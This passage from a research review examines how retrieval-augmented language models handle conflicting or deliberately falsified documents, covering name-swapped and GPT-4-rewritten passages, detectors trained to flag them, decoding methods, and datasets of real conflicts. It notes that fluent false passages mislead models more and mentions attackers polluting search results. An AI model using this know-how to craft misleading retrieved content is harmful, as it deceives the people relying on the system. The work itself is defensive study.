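*Memory vs. Context?* later tested 31 models. Every model followed the false claim more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced a one-sentence false statement. The median increase was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57. To check whether length alone could cause this, the researchers put 128 tokens about plant-cell biology between the one-sentence statement and the question. This irrelevant text raised the share of false answers by 64 points in one model from Pythia, an older open family. Its effect in other families was inconsistent,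 and it lowered the share by 39 points in one Ministral-3 model. Length alone therefore can't explain an increase that appeared in every model.

The experiment doesn't prove that coherence is the cause, though, because it used a single sentence for comparison rather than an incoherent passage of the same length. A longer passage can also repeat the false claim. When the researchers stated the claim twice, Pythia models of every size gave the false answer 85% to 97% of the time.

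Tighidet and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of conflict with a model's memory. They tested three recent models and found that accuracy fell as they replaced up to half of a document's details with invented ones, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. Their replacement rules kept every version consistent, so internal contradictions can't explain the drop. Documents that mix familiar and altered facts, as name-swapped passages do, seem to be harder for models to use than entirely unfamiliar ones.

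When passages disagree, the effect of length depends on which answer a passage supports. ChatGPT usually chose the longer passage, and it chose the counter-answer much less often when Xie and colleagues cut the passage supporting it to a bare claim. Cutting the passage for ChatGPT's original answer in the same way made little difference, with ChatGPT choosing that answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% before. A model may need an explanation to switch to a new answer, while a bare claim may be enough for it to keep its original one.

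### Do models prefer machine-written text?

If language models were more likely to follow machine-written text than human text, GPT-4's rewrites would have an advantage over name-swapped Wikipedia passages no matter how well the swapped names fit. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) found what looks like such a bias. For each question, the researchers gave each model the top result from a Wikipedia search and a background passage that a language model had written from the question. They kept only questions where the two passages, given separately, led the model to different answers, exactly one of which was right. The two kinds of passage differed in average length by less than 3%, and their order was random.

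On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91.3% correctly when the generated passage was right and only 17.7% when the retrieved passage was right. To measure the preference, the researchers compared the share of answers that matched the generated passage, *ρ*<sub>gen</sub>, with the share that matched the retrieved one, *ρ*<sub>ret</sub>:

$$DiffGR = \frac{\rho_{gen} - \rho_{ret}}{\rho_{gen} + \rho_{ret}}$$

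A score of 1 means that the model always follows the generated passage, and −1 that it always follows the retrieved one.

A model may prefer its own passage because it repeats the answer the model would give from memory. A test of this explanation used only questions on which the model's answer from memory differed from both passages. When the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 still followed its own generated passage 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%, for a score of 0.68. Memory could still play a part, because the model also generated the passage from what it had learned, even though it answered differently when asked directly. But GPT-3.5 preferred passages by Llama2-13B almost as strongly, with a score of 0.63, so the effect isn't limited to a model's own writing.

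The study identified two other likely causes, similarity to the question and completeness. Generated passages shared more words with the question, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. This is only a correlation, since the researchers found it hard to produce passages that answered a question without resembling it. The evidence on completeness is more direct. Retrieved passages are fixed-length pieces of longer articles, so they often start or stop mid-explanation. When the researchers had models write longer passages and cut them to the same length, the preference score fell from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama2-13B. Cutting only at sentence ends made little difference, so the missing content mattered more than the broken sentences.

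A later study, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024), separated the machine's style from the content by having GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B paraphrase human-written passages without changing the facts. When the original and the paraphrase gave the same answer, neither model consistently preferred its own paraphrase. The measure was weak because it relied on the models' own reports of which passage they had used.

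The tests with conflicting answers are more convincing because the answer shows which passage the model followed. On Natural Questions, who wrote the passage made almost no difference to GPT-3.5's choice. It chose the true passage 70.3% of the time when a human had written it and GPT-3.5 had written the false one, and 70.9% of the time when the authorship was reversed.

However, Chen and colleagues made the false passages by replacing the right answer with a wrong one. The unchanged text may have helped the models find the truth, as it did in Xie and colleagues' swapped passages. GPT-3.5 chose the true passage 58.6% of the time even on questions it had failed five times without documents. When both passages were false, it chose its own over the human one about 64% of the time, so it may still have some preference for its own writing when nothing else favours either passage.

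The preference also reappeared when the researchers had models write a passage directly from a question and its answer. GPT-3.5 preferred these passages to human ones in 86% of cases on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, a set of questions from Microsoft's search engine. Llama2-70B did so in 38% and 57%. Each test used 100 passages, but GPT-3.5's figures are too high to be chance. Together with its neutral response to paraphrases, these results suggest that GPT-3.5 favored text tailored to the question, not machine-written prose as such. Passages of more than 300 words had no consistent advantage over shorter ones.

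Outside question answering, *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports that language models favour machine-written product descriptions and paper abstracts. People who didn't know the source chose human-written product descriptions about twice as often as machine-written ones, but they chose GPT-4's abstracts in 167 of 255 cases. These choices reflect which text is more appealing, so they don't show which of two conflicting facts a model would accept.

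### What could explain the gap in MacNoise

MacNoise has several of these differences. GPT-4 had the question in its prompt and had to write a passage that answered it. Its rewrites are also more complete. The original Victoria's Secret passage and its name-swapped version both break off mid-sentence while describing a *Newsweek* report, whereas GPT-4's version is not cut off. GPT-3.5 may have followed the rewrites because they were more direct or more complete, not only because the names matched.

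Visible mismatches probably don't explain the whole gap. Hong and colleagues found them in 27.5% of the substituted passages they examined, which would be about 53 of the 191 passages altered at the 15% rate. At that rate, GPT-3.5 answered 30 more questions correctly with substitution than with MacNoise. Mismatches alone could explain this only if they prevented a wrong answer in more than half of the 53 cases, but GPT-3.5 answered only about half the questions correctly even with unaltered passages. However, the true gap could be smaller, given the sampling error, and mismatches that the human examiners missed may also have affected GPT-3.5's answers.

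The worked examples may also have contributed. They contained different numbers of altered passages, and each set was followed by the right answer, so they could have taught GPT-3.5 to disregard such passages. That would be easier when a passage has a badly placed name than when it tells a coherent story.

To isolate the effect of coherence, a researcher could have GPT-4 paraphrase every retrieved passage without changing its facts, then make two false versions of each paraphrased gold document. The first would replace the correct answer with a wrong one by rule. For the second, GPT-4 would use the same wrong answer and revise the surrounding text to fit it. If both versions were the same length, any difference in a reader model's score would come mainly from how well the text fits the false answer.

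## Training models to detect or resist misleading documents

Exact-match scores measure only how often documents mislead a reader. Training detectors can help show whether name-swapped passages and machine rewrites share features that a model could learn to recognise. A detector that catches only the kind it was trained on has learned to recognise one method of alteration, while one that also catches the other kind has probably learned something about false passages in general. Hong and colleagues trained detectors on each kind separately and on both together.

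### A detector inside the reader

They built the detector, which they call a discriminator, into FiD. It is a single extra layer that takes the encoder's output for each passage and calculates the probability that the passage was altered. The encoder, decoder and discriminator train together, so the encoder learns to represent signs of alteration as well as information about the answer.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

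$$L = L_{qa} + L_{bce} + L_{contra}$$

The first keeps the model answering questions. If *H* stands for all the encoded passages and *y* for the gold answer, then

$$L_{qa} = -\log p(y \mid H)$$

This loss is low when the decoder gives the gold answer a high probability, even if some of the passages support another answer.

The second loss scores the verdict on each passage. Let *p<sub>m</sub>* be the discriminator's probability that passage *m* is altered, and let *t<sub>m</sub>* be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. With *M* passages,

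$$L_{bce} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[t_m \log p_m + (1-t_m)\log(1-p_m)\big]$$

Most passages are unaltered, so a discriminator could keep this loss fairly low by calling nearly everything original. The third loss counters this by comparing the scores of passages retrieved for the same question:

$$L_{contra} = -\log \frac{\sum_{\text{altered}} e^{p_m}}{\sum_{\text{all}} e^{p_m}}$$

Suppose two of five passages are altered. If the discriminator gives all five the same probability, the fraction is 2/5 and the loss is 0.92. If it gives the altered passages 0.9 and the others 0.1, the loss falls to 0.52.

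FiD encodes each passage separately, so the discriminator never compares passages with one another, even though this loss compares scores. It has to rely on facts the model has learned, the coherence of each passage, or surface features of the text.

The discriminator's verdict helps FiD's decoder only indirectly, through the changed encodings. For GPT-3.5, Hong and colleagues wrote a verdict into the prompt. The prompt gives the passages, an instruction to find and ignore any with wrong information, the question, and then a line naming the altered passages and the ones to use instead. GPT-3.5 completes this line itself in one version of the test, and FiD's discriminator completes it in the other. The researchers' poster shows an example that asks who proposed the heliocentric theory. The answer is Carl Sagan when the line names the wrong passages and Nicolaus Copernicus when it names the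 right ones.

### How well the detector works

Precision is the share of flagged passages that are altered, and recall is the share of altered passages that the detector flags. The table gives both as percentages at the lowest perturbation rate. Each detector was trained only on Natural Questions, with the same kind of alteration it faced in the test.

| Questions | Alteration | Precision | Recall |
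|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Entity substitution | 93.6 | 61.3 |
| Natural Questions | MacNoise | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA | Entity substitution | 80.4 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA | MacNoise | 94.3 | 41.7 |

On Natural Questions, a trained detector spotted substitution and MacNoise passages about equally well, although GPT-3.5 had more trouble answering from the MacNoise passages. At the highest rate, precision was 96.3% for both, and recall was 68.7% for substitution and 69.3% for MacNoise. At the lowest rate, the detector caught about 121 of the 191 rewrites and wrongly flagged only about three other passages.

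Hong and colleagues trained a separate model for each perturbation rate, which favoured the detector because each model could learn how common altered passages would be. They argue that a developer could estimate this rate by sampling the web, although they also say it keeps changing.

The discriminator also benefits because only passages containing a replaceable answer are eligible to be falsified. At the highest rate, 453 of the roughly 615 eligible passages are false, so a rule that flagged all of them without checking any facts would reach 74% precision and 100% recall. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 85, compared with 81 for the discriminator trained on MacNoise. A real system can't identify the eligible passages perfectly, but it can judge whether a passage seems to answer the question. The discriminator's 96% precision shows that it learned more than this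 rule, but its F1 score at the highest rate is less impressive than it looks.

TriviaQA is a harder test because the detectors had not trained on its questions or its altered passages. Recall fell by only 3.5 points for name swaps but by 21.7 for MacNoise, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. A change of questions alone should have affected both kinds. One difference is that the same program made the name swaps for both datasets, whereas both GPT-4 and its prompt had changed between the two halves of MacNoise. The detector may have learned features of the earlier rewriting that were less common in the later one. The name-swap detector produced many more false positives on TriviaQA, which complicates the comparison, but F1 still fell by 19 points for MacNoise compared with 7 for name swaps.

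GPT-3.5 did little better than chance when it had to find the altered passages itself. On the Natural Questions half of MacNoise, its precision was 17.7% when 14.9% of passages were altered, compared with 14.9% for random flagging. Its recall was about 51%. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 43% of all passages at the lowest alteration rate and 47% at the highest, so the share it flagged barely changed with the number of altered passages.

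### From detection to better answers

The next table shows exact match averaged over the three perturbation rates. The "own verdict" column gives GPT-3.5's score when it identified the altered passages itself.

| Test | GPT-3.5 alone | Own verdict | Discriminator's verdict | FiD alone | FiD with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, substitution | 31.4 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 38.1 | 44.3 |
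| Natural Questions, MacNoise | 22.8 | 28.1 | 29.6 | 39.5 | 41.2 |
| TriviaQA, MacNoise | 52.5 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 46.3 | 54.1 |

GPT-3.5 gained 6.8 points on the Natural Questions half of MacNoise with the discriminator's verdicts, and 5.3 points with its own nearly random ones. The discriminator's verdicts therefore added only 1.5 points over GPT-3.5's own, compared with more than five on name swaps and on TriviaQA. The prompt's warning that some passages might be wrong may have led GPT-3.5 to rely more on memory, though the same prompt slightly lowered its score on name swaps.

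GPT-3.5 improves greatly on TriviaQA even though the detector's recall is weak on that dataset. TriviaQA has more intact gold documents, and GPT-3.5 has more of the answers in memory, so it has more correct information to use when it ignores a false passage. The detector's verdict also made GPT-3.5's scores depend less on which worked example was in the prompt. But at the two higher perturbation rates, GPT-3.5 still did worse on both halves of MacNoise than with no passages. Hong and colleagues conclude that a model does better relying on memory alone when the retrieved documents are severely contaminated.

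FiD gained only 1.7 points on the Natural Questions half of MacNoise, although its discriminator was as accurate there as on name swaps. Detecting a false passage doesn't guarantee that the decoder will ignore it. The gains may also come partly from training on altered passages. Plain FiD seems to have trained only on unaltered ones, in which case the version with the discriminator also had more practice answering questions when some of the evidence was false. Testing a reader trained on altered passages without a discriminator would help separate the two effects.

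An ablation that removed one loss at a time suggests that most of the improvement comes from the classification loss. On name-swapped passages, FiD averaged 38.2 without a discriminator, 43.0 with the classification loss and 44.3 with the contrastive loss as well. Adding the contrastive loss gained only about three questions out of 256 and left detection unchanged, with an F1 of about 77 either way.

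In the May 2023 version of the paper, which had no contrastive loss, Hong and colleagues found that adding the discriminator cut FiD's score on entirely unaltered passages from 62.9 to 50.8. They blamed this partly on training in which some passages were always false. The drop is gone in the later version. The contrastive loss may be the reason, but they had also started averaging the classification loss over the passages instead of summing it, which gives it much less weight relative to the question-answering loss. The ablation doesn't include unaltered passages, so it is unclear which change helped.

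A prompt to disregard flagged passages leaves them in place and relies on the model to follow the instruction. *CrAM* avoids that reliance for models whose internal workings are accessible. It takes a credibility score for each document, finds the attention heads (the parts of the network that pass information between words) that most influence the answer, and reduces the weight they give to low-scoring documents. The method still needs accurate scores, and if they came from a detector that had learned the wrong features, its mistakes would carry over into the weighting.

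### Does one detector catch both kinds?

Hong and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of misleading passage carries over to the other. They trained one FiD discriminator on name swaps, one on MacNoise and one on both, then tested each on both kinds of passage. The one trained on both could handle both, and they conclude that a system needs both kinds of training to do so. They recommend keeping the two datasets for that purpose. This suggests that the two kinds of passage carry different signals, and that a detector learns at least partly how a passage was made.

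The evidence for this is indirect, because the comparison uses exact match rather than detection scores. Even the discriminator trained on MacNoise raised FiD's average on those passages by less than two points, so a worse detector could make very little visible difference. Joint training also pooled the two datasets, so some of its benefit could have come from the additional examples. Each detector's precision and recall on the other kind of passage would be much more direct evidence.

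### Possible shortcuts

The MacNoise rewrites have no mismatched names to give them away, but they may offer a detector other shortcuts.

The prompt asked for a completely different style, and the researchers left the unaltered passages unchanged, so every passage in the new style is labeled "altered". A discriminator could learn to tell GPT's prose from Wikipedia's without checking facts.

The ending of a passage may also reveal that it is a machine rewrite, because the retriever's 100-word passages often stop mid-sentence. In all four examples printed in the paper, the original breaks off without a full stop and the rewrite finishes its last sentence. The original about the Buffalo Bills, for instance, stops at "the Bills have won a". The original on Canadian geography also starts mid-sentence, and GPT-4 gave it a proper beginning. A rule that flagged every passage with a complete ending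 would correctly separate these four originals from their rewrites, but it would catch none of the name-swapped versions, which break off where the originals do.

Length is a weaker clue. A prompt that controls it, as NOVA's does, would still do nothing about style.

However, the discriminator can't be making full use of these clues. If complete endings were as reliable across the dataset as they are in the printed examples, a discriminator that relied on them would catch nearly every rewrite, but this one missed more than a third on Natural Questions. Some of those misses are labeling mistakes, but the audit found too few of these to explain most of the misses.

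The detector caught more than 60% of the passages with swapped names, over twice the share in which human auditors had found a mismatch, so visible mismatches can't explain all of its detections. Knowledge of the facts probably isn't the whole explanation either, because FiD can recall few of the answers without passages, though rejecting a wrong answer may be easier than producing the right one.

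Both methods altered the same passages, so the researchers could check whether the two detectors caught the same passages. A large overlap would suggest that both detectors relied on something the two versions share, such as a changed familiar fact, while a small overlap would suggest that they relied on features of the writing.

Hong and colleagues argue that the detector relies on neither shortcuts nor memorization, because FiD trained on name swaps from Natural Questions also became more robust to name swaps in TriviaQA. But the same program altered both datasets, so any shortcut it created in one would also work in the other. They are more cautious in the limitations section, where they acknowledge that text from language models "can still be deemed synthetic and artifactual".

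A simple control would be to have GPT-4 reword some of the gold documents using the same style instructions but without changing any facts, and then run the existing detector on them. If the detector flagged these true passages about as often as the false ones, it would be detecting GPT-4's writing rather than false claims. The high precision in the published tests can't rule this out, because none of the unaltered passages came from a language model. To train a detector without this shortcut, researchers would also need to reword the true passages in the training set, and give true and false passages the same length and the same sort of ending.

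### Training models to follow the altered passage

The discriminator learns to treat a passage as unreliable when another name has replaced the right answer, but such passages can also be used to train models to follow the text. *Faithfulness-QA* has 99,094 items for training models to give the substitute answer, which is also what Longpre and colleagues wanted from their reader models.

The dataset uses the older method of entity substitution, although language models can now write fluent alternatives cheaply. A program takes 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA and draws replacements from a bank of 76,953 entities. This takes about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer. An AI agent built the dataset and drafted the paper under human supervision.

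Reusing the method reproduces its known faults. In a passage about the actor David Soul, the program replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar", so the text says he was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. The program also doesn't adjust pronouns or shortened names. If the right answer is usually the name that doesn't fit, a model may learn the shortcut of picking that name instead of following the passage. Each item also includes the original passage, so a developer could reduce this risk by training on both versions.

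An automated audit of 200 items found no errors, but it covered only the SQuAD half and checked only basic properties, such as whether the new name was present and the old one gone. One of the three examples printed in the paper, from the TriviaQA half, appears to fail that check. The question is which island group uses the rufiyaa as its currency. The required answer is Sri Lanka, but the altered passage as printed still names the Maldives. Training on such an item would reward a model for contradicting its document, which is the opposite of the dataset's purpose. Nobody has yet reported training a model on the dataset, so its effect is unknown.

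### Changing the writer between training and testing

One way to keep a model from learning a particular writer's habits is to test it on documents by a different writer. Hong and colleagues did this to some extent, but both of their writers were OpenAI models. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used models from different companies, with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for training and OpenAI's GPT-4o for testing.

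Their noise is in the questions rather than the documents. Some questions contain a false premise, such as one that attributes the Mona Lisa to Michelangelo while asking who painted it. Others state a mistaken belief, for instance that Steve Jobs still runs Apple, and the rest add an unrelated sentence. The instructions forbid words like "actually" and "despite", which could give the false statement away. The MacNoise prompt lacks this kind of precaution.

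Liu and colleagues then trained a ranking model to choose documents that keep a reader on course. For each training question, they made five distorted versions and had a language model answer each one with a given document. The document's target score is the share of correct answers:

$$s = \frac{\text{correct answers with the document}}{\text{distorted versions of the question}}$$

A document that leads to the right answer in four of the five trials scores 0.8. The ranking model learns to predict this score from the question and the document, so the system doesn't have to repeat the five trials for every new question.

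On 3,610 distorted Natural Questions, accuracy was 52.6% with this model and 40.9% with an ordinary ranking model. The gain can't depend on phrasing peculiar to Qwen, because GPT-4o wrote the test questions. But Qwen and GPT-4o followed the same instructions, so any pattern the instructions create would appear in both training and testing. The same is true of MacNoise.

Protection against one kind of noise transferred poorly to others. When Liu and colleagues left false premises out of the training data, accuracy on questions with false premises fell from 50.2% to 45.4%, while accuracy on questions with an unrelated sentence changed little. Leaving out mistaken beliefs lowered accuracy on that type from 53.5% to 45.2%. They kept the amount of training data constant, so a smaller training set can't explain the losses. The joint training on name swaps and MacNoise lacked this control.

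## Comparisons with conflicts that occur naturally

Manufactured documents are a good test only if models respond to them much as they would to conflicting search results. Text written by a language model looks more like real evidence than templated text does, but models don't necessarily respond to it more as they would to real evidence. Conflicts between web pages also have different causes from the conflicts researchers usually create.

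### Real evidence for real claims

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence, in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The 1,329 claims came from seven sources, mostly fact-checking sites, in countries including the United States, India and Sri Lanka. Each claim has up to five pieces of evidence. One is the fact-checker's summary, and the others are paragraphs from pages that Google and Bing returned for the claim. Two paid annotators read each pair and recorded whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

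The researchers compared DRUID with two manufactured datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA. CounterFact creates claims by filling templates with altered facts, for example that Thomas Ong, who is Singaporean, is a citizen of Pakistan. Its supporting evidence repeats the claim, and its refuting evidence gives the true answer. ConflictQA uses model answers collected by Xie and colleagues as claims and the same team's counter-memories as refuting evidence.

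Half of the evidence in DRUID had no clear stance or was insufficient, a category that the manufactured datasets don't have. DRUID's real evidence was also longer and more often hedged, and it mentioned fewer of the names in the claim. CounterFact differed most from it, with short, simple sentences that often repeated the claim word for word. ConflictQA was much closer to the real evidence.

To measure conflict with memory, Hagström and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to judge each claim without evidence. They counted a conflict when the model's verdict was the opposite of the evidence's stance:

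| Dataset | Stance of the evidence | Conflicts with memory |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Supports the claim | 97.4% |
| ConflictQA | Refutes the claim (counter-memory) | 71.2% |
| DRUID | Supports the claim | 58.1% |

The first figure is high by design, since CounterFact's supporting evidence repeats a false claim. The researchers describe memory conflicts as rare in retrieved text. The 58% rate seems inconsistent with this, but it covers only evidence that clearly supports the claim. Insufficient evidence can't produce a conflict under their definition, so the rate for everything in DRUID must be below half. It would probably be lower still for everyday questions, because fact-checkers choose claims that somebody disputes.

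### How far evidence moves a model

The researchers also wanted to know how much the evidence changed a model's verdict, which could be "True", "False" or "None". Let *P*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) be the probability that the model gives to verdict *t* without the evidence, and *P*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) the probability with it. They express each change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

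$$\Delta(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_1(t)-P_0(t)}{1-P_0(t)} & \text{if } P_1(t) \ge P_0(t) \\[8pt] \dfrac{P_1(t)-P_0(t)}{P_0(t)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score, called accumulated context usage or ACU, is the average over the three verdicts:

$$ACU = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t} D(t)\,\Delta(t)$$

Here *D*(*t*) is 1 for the verdict that fits the evidence and −1 for the other two. The score runs from −1 to 1.

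Suppose a model first assigns a probability of 60% to "True", 20% to "None" and 20% to "False". After it reads refuting evidence, the probabilities change to 30%, 10% and 60%. "True" and "None" each lose half their probability, and "False" gains 40 points out of a possible 80, which is also half. All three changes are in the right direction, so the score is 0.5.

If "True" had instead risen to 80% and the other two had fallen to 10% each, the score would be −0.17. Hagström and colleagues call a negative score context-repulsion, because the model has moved away from the evidence. Although the model now gives the wrong verdict a higher probability, the score is only slightly negative because the fall in "None" raises it.

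On both manufactured datasets, supporting evidence moved Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B much more than refuting evidence did, and refuting evidence often pushed them the wrong way. On DRUID, the models rarely moved away from the evidence, and supporting evidence had a weaker effect. Testing only on the manufactured datasets would therefore have overstated how easily these models accept confirmation and how strongly they resist correction.

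ConflictQA resembled the real evidence more closely than CounterFact did, yet it produced the strongest repulsion and the highest scores for supporting evidence. Hagström and colleagues suggest that its supporting passages had an advantage because language models had written many of them to match models' memory. The repulsion may arise because the comparison counts all counter-memories as refuting the original answer, although some, such as the passage about EuroBasket and cycling, don't rule it out.

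No single feature of a passage strongly predicted its effect on the models in DRUID. In ConflictQA, the share of the claim's words that appeared in a supporting passage was the best predictor of its effect, but the same measure predicted little about the effect of DRUID's real evidence. The models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site. Such pages tend to discuss the claim directly and firmly, which separate measures of wording may not capture.

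These results come from checking claims and may not carry over to answering questions. The two models are small and behaved very differently. ConflictQA was also built around the memorized answers of other models, including Llama 2 7B, so its passages weren't true counter-memories for either model tested. The comparison also left out MacNoise, whose rewrites start from real passages and might have looked more natural than text written from scratch.

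### Decoding methods on altered and original passages

Manufactured conflicts can also make a remedy look better than it is. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, choosing each token by its probability. A method called context-aware decoding, or CAD, computes these probabilities with the passage (*p*<sub>2</sub>) and without it (*p*<sub>1</sub>), then boosts the tokens that the passage made more likely:

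$$\text{score}(y) = \log p_2(y) + \alpha\,[\log p_2(y) - \log p_1(y)]$$

This pushes the model towards the passage whether or not the passage contradicts its memory. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more selective method, COIECD. It checks how surprising each token is, given how uncertain the model was without the passage. It treats tokens outside an expected range as signs of conflict and boosts only those. At the paper's setting (α = 1), the formula for all other tokens reduces to ordinary decoding with the passage.

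They tested the methods on name-swapped passages from Longpre and colleagues' program and on original passages from Natural Questions. They divided the original questions according to whether the passage conflicted with what the model already knew. The passages contained the dataset's answer in every case, so the model was always supposed to follow them. The exact-match scores for LLaMA2-13B were:

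| Passages | Ordinary decoding | CAD | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-swapped | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Original, conflict with memory | 38.5 | 40.5 | 39.9 |
| Original, no conflict | 73.1 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| All original passages | 46.5 | 46.8 | 47.4 |

CAD gained about seven points on swapped names but only two on natural conflicts, and it lost more than five when there was no conflict. It gained almost nothing across all the original passages. The effect varied by model, though. CAD raised OPT-6.7B's scores on both kinds of passage and lowered FLAN-T5-3B's on both.

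Yuan and colleagues then varied the share of conflicting questions. When the conflicts came from name swaps, CAD started far below ordinary decoding and improved as the share of conflicts grew. With natural conflicts, it did not improve. They conclude that counterfactual data alone can't establish whether a decoding method works.

Even COIECD lost its advantage when the passages came from real search. On questions where the model's memory was no help, the researchers gave it the top passage from the trained retriever. Ordinary decoding and COIECD both scored 16.8, and CAD scored 16.2. COIECD gained about one point when the researchers filtered out the unhelpful passages. The original passages in these tests were supposed to be right, so the experiments measure how well models follow real documents, not how well they resist false ones.

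### What real sources disagree about

Conflicting answers are common even when a question is clear. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, took 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had marked as unambiguous and collected up to ten Google results for each. Paid workers found more than one answer in the results for about a quarter of the questions. For example, a search for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album turned up dates in 2003 and 2011.

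Liu and colleagues also trained Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, using Hong and colleagues' instruction to find and ignore altered passages. The training examples labelled real search results that supported a wrong answer as "perturbed". On questions with conflicting results, the model's exact match score was 38.2, compared with 44.4 after training on the questions and results alone. Training on the workers' one-sentence explanations raised the score to 47.3.

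Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difference between real conflicts and passages with a few swapped names. The wording of a false web page may not show that it was altered, so a model can't learn to recognise it from the wording. However, the model trained to find altered passages also did worse than the basic version on name-swapped passages. The experiment suggests that real conflicts are poor training material for this method, but it doesn't show how well a detector trained on manufactured passages would handle real conflicts.

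Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, looked at why search results disagree. They took 458 queries from existing datasets, with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two experts labelled each case independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The researchers also defined what a good response to each type would be:

| Type | Queries | Expected response |
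|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the compatible answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the latest information |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the inaccurate source |

Only five of the 458 queries involved misinformation, the type of conflict that most manufactured documents imitate. One asks when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out. The season ran from April 4 to May 30, 2017, but a page gives May 30 as the release date, apparently by mistake. Cattan and colleagues think misinformation is rare partly because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. They also warn that the proportions reflect their choice of queries, which came from datasets about changing facts, ambiguous questions and controversies. An attacker who pollutes search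 results, as in some tests of search agents, could make misinformation much more common.

Outdated pages outnumbered inaccurate ones by twelve to one. The MacNoise passage about the Buffalo Bills was meant to be false but had become true, so it resembles a real search conflict more closely than intended, because one document is older than the other.

The models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, included the correct answer 87% to 92% of the time on queries that had only one. But they gave the expected kind of response to only 59% to 68% of all queries, according to a language-model judge that agreed with people on 89% of a sample. Telling the models which type of conflict they faced raised that score by 24 points on average. On conflicting opinions, the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on rose from 36.2% to 87.9%. Its usual mistake on those queries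 was to present only one side or heavily favour it, which a test with one right answer and one false document can't detect.

Newer models are better at recognising the type of conflict, but they still often get it wrong. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 406 of the same queries to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which identified the type correctly 70.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct 61.3% of the time on identical inputs.

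### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Some real conflicts have no single right answer because both sources are equally credible. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) started from the warning tags that Wikipedia editors attach to contradictory text. They examined 261 tags, found that 130 were valid, and wrote 253 questions, each with two conflicting passages. For a question about how many monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, one passage gives two and the other three.

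About 36% of the contradictions require some reasoning to find. In one example, one passage gives the number of survivors from the sinking of the *Lusitania*, and the other says that 1,959 people were aboard and 1,195 died. A reader has to subtract to see that the second passage implies 764 survivors, which conflicts with the first. Swapping one name for another rarely creates a conflict like this.

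Hou and colleagues graded five models by hand on 48 questions. They counted a response as correct only if it gave both answers, made clear that they conflicted and favoured neither. Llama-3-70B was correct on 10.4% of the questions and GPT-4 on 6.3%. When instructed to consider contradictions, Llama-3-70B reached 43.8%, but GPT-4 only 10.4%. Most of Llama's improvement came from contradictions visible on the surface, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%, compared with a rise from 5.9% to 17.6% on those that needed reasoning.

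When the researchers asked only whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 found and explained the contradiction about 88% of the time. After they edited the passages to remove the contradictions, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the pairs as consistent and wrongly reported a conflict in the rest. A test with only contradictory passages would have missed these false alarms. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

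### A dataset that combines real and generated conflicts

ContextConflict, a dataset from September 2026, is far larger than these collections. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, assembled its 5,781 items from ten existing sources. They kept 4,047 items (70%) unchanged and used GPT-5 to add material to the other 1,734. Each of the six types of conflict has between 787 and 1,020 items.

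GPT-5 could write conflicting evidence or attach dates, but it never decided the right answer. That came from the original dataset or from human annotators. How much checking an item received depended on how easily the new material could change its answer:

- For logic problems, GPT-5 could add one or two statements that led the reasoning elsewhere. Two people annotated every resulting item again.
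- For questions about facts that change over time, GPT-5 added dates to existing statements. Two people verified every item.
- For scientific claims, GPT-5 wrote opposing findings in the style of the originals. The prompt banned simple negation and asked for plausible rebuttals, such as different experimental results. The researchers audited 30% of the items.
- For items they left unaltered, the researchers checked 10%.

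The 70% figure overstates how much of the dataset is natural. All 1,000 ambiguity items come from AmbigDocs, which the researchers list as synthetic. Adding these to the items that GPT-5 altered brings the synthetic share to at least 47%. Some medical items are also rival diagnoses that a language model appears to have produced under different prompts. Other items, such as news articles from outlets with different politics, are closer to real disagreement.

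For three types of conflict, a model had to find the correct answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the seven models:

| Model | Conflicting reasoning | Misinformation | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 |
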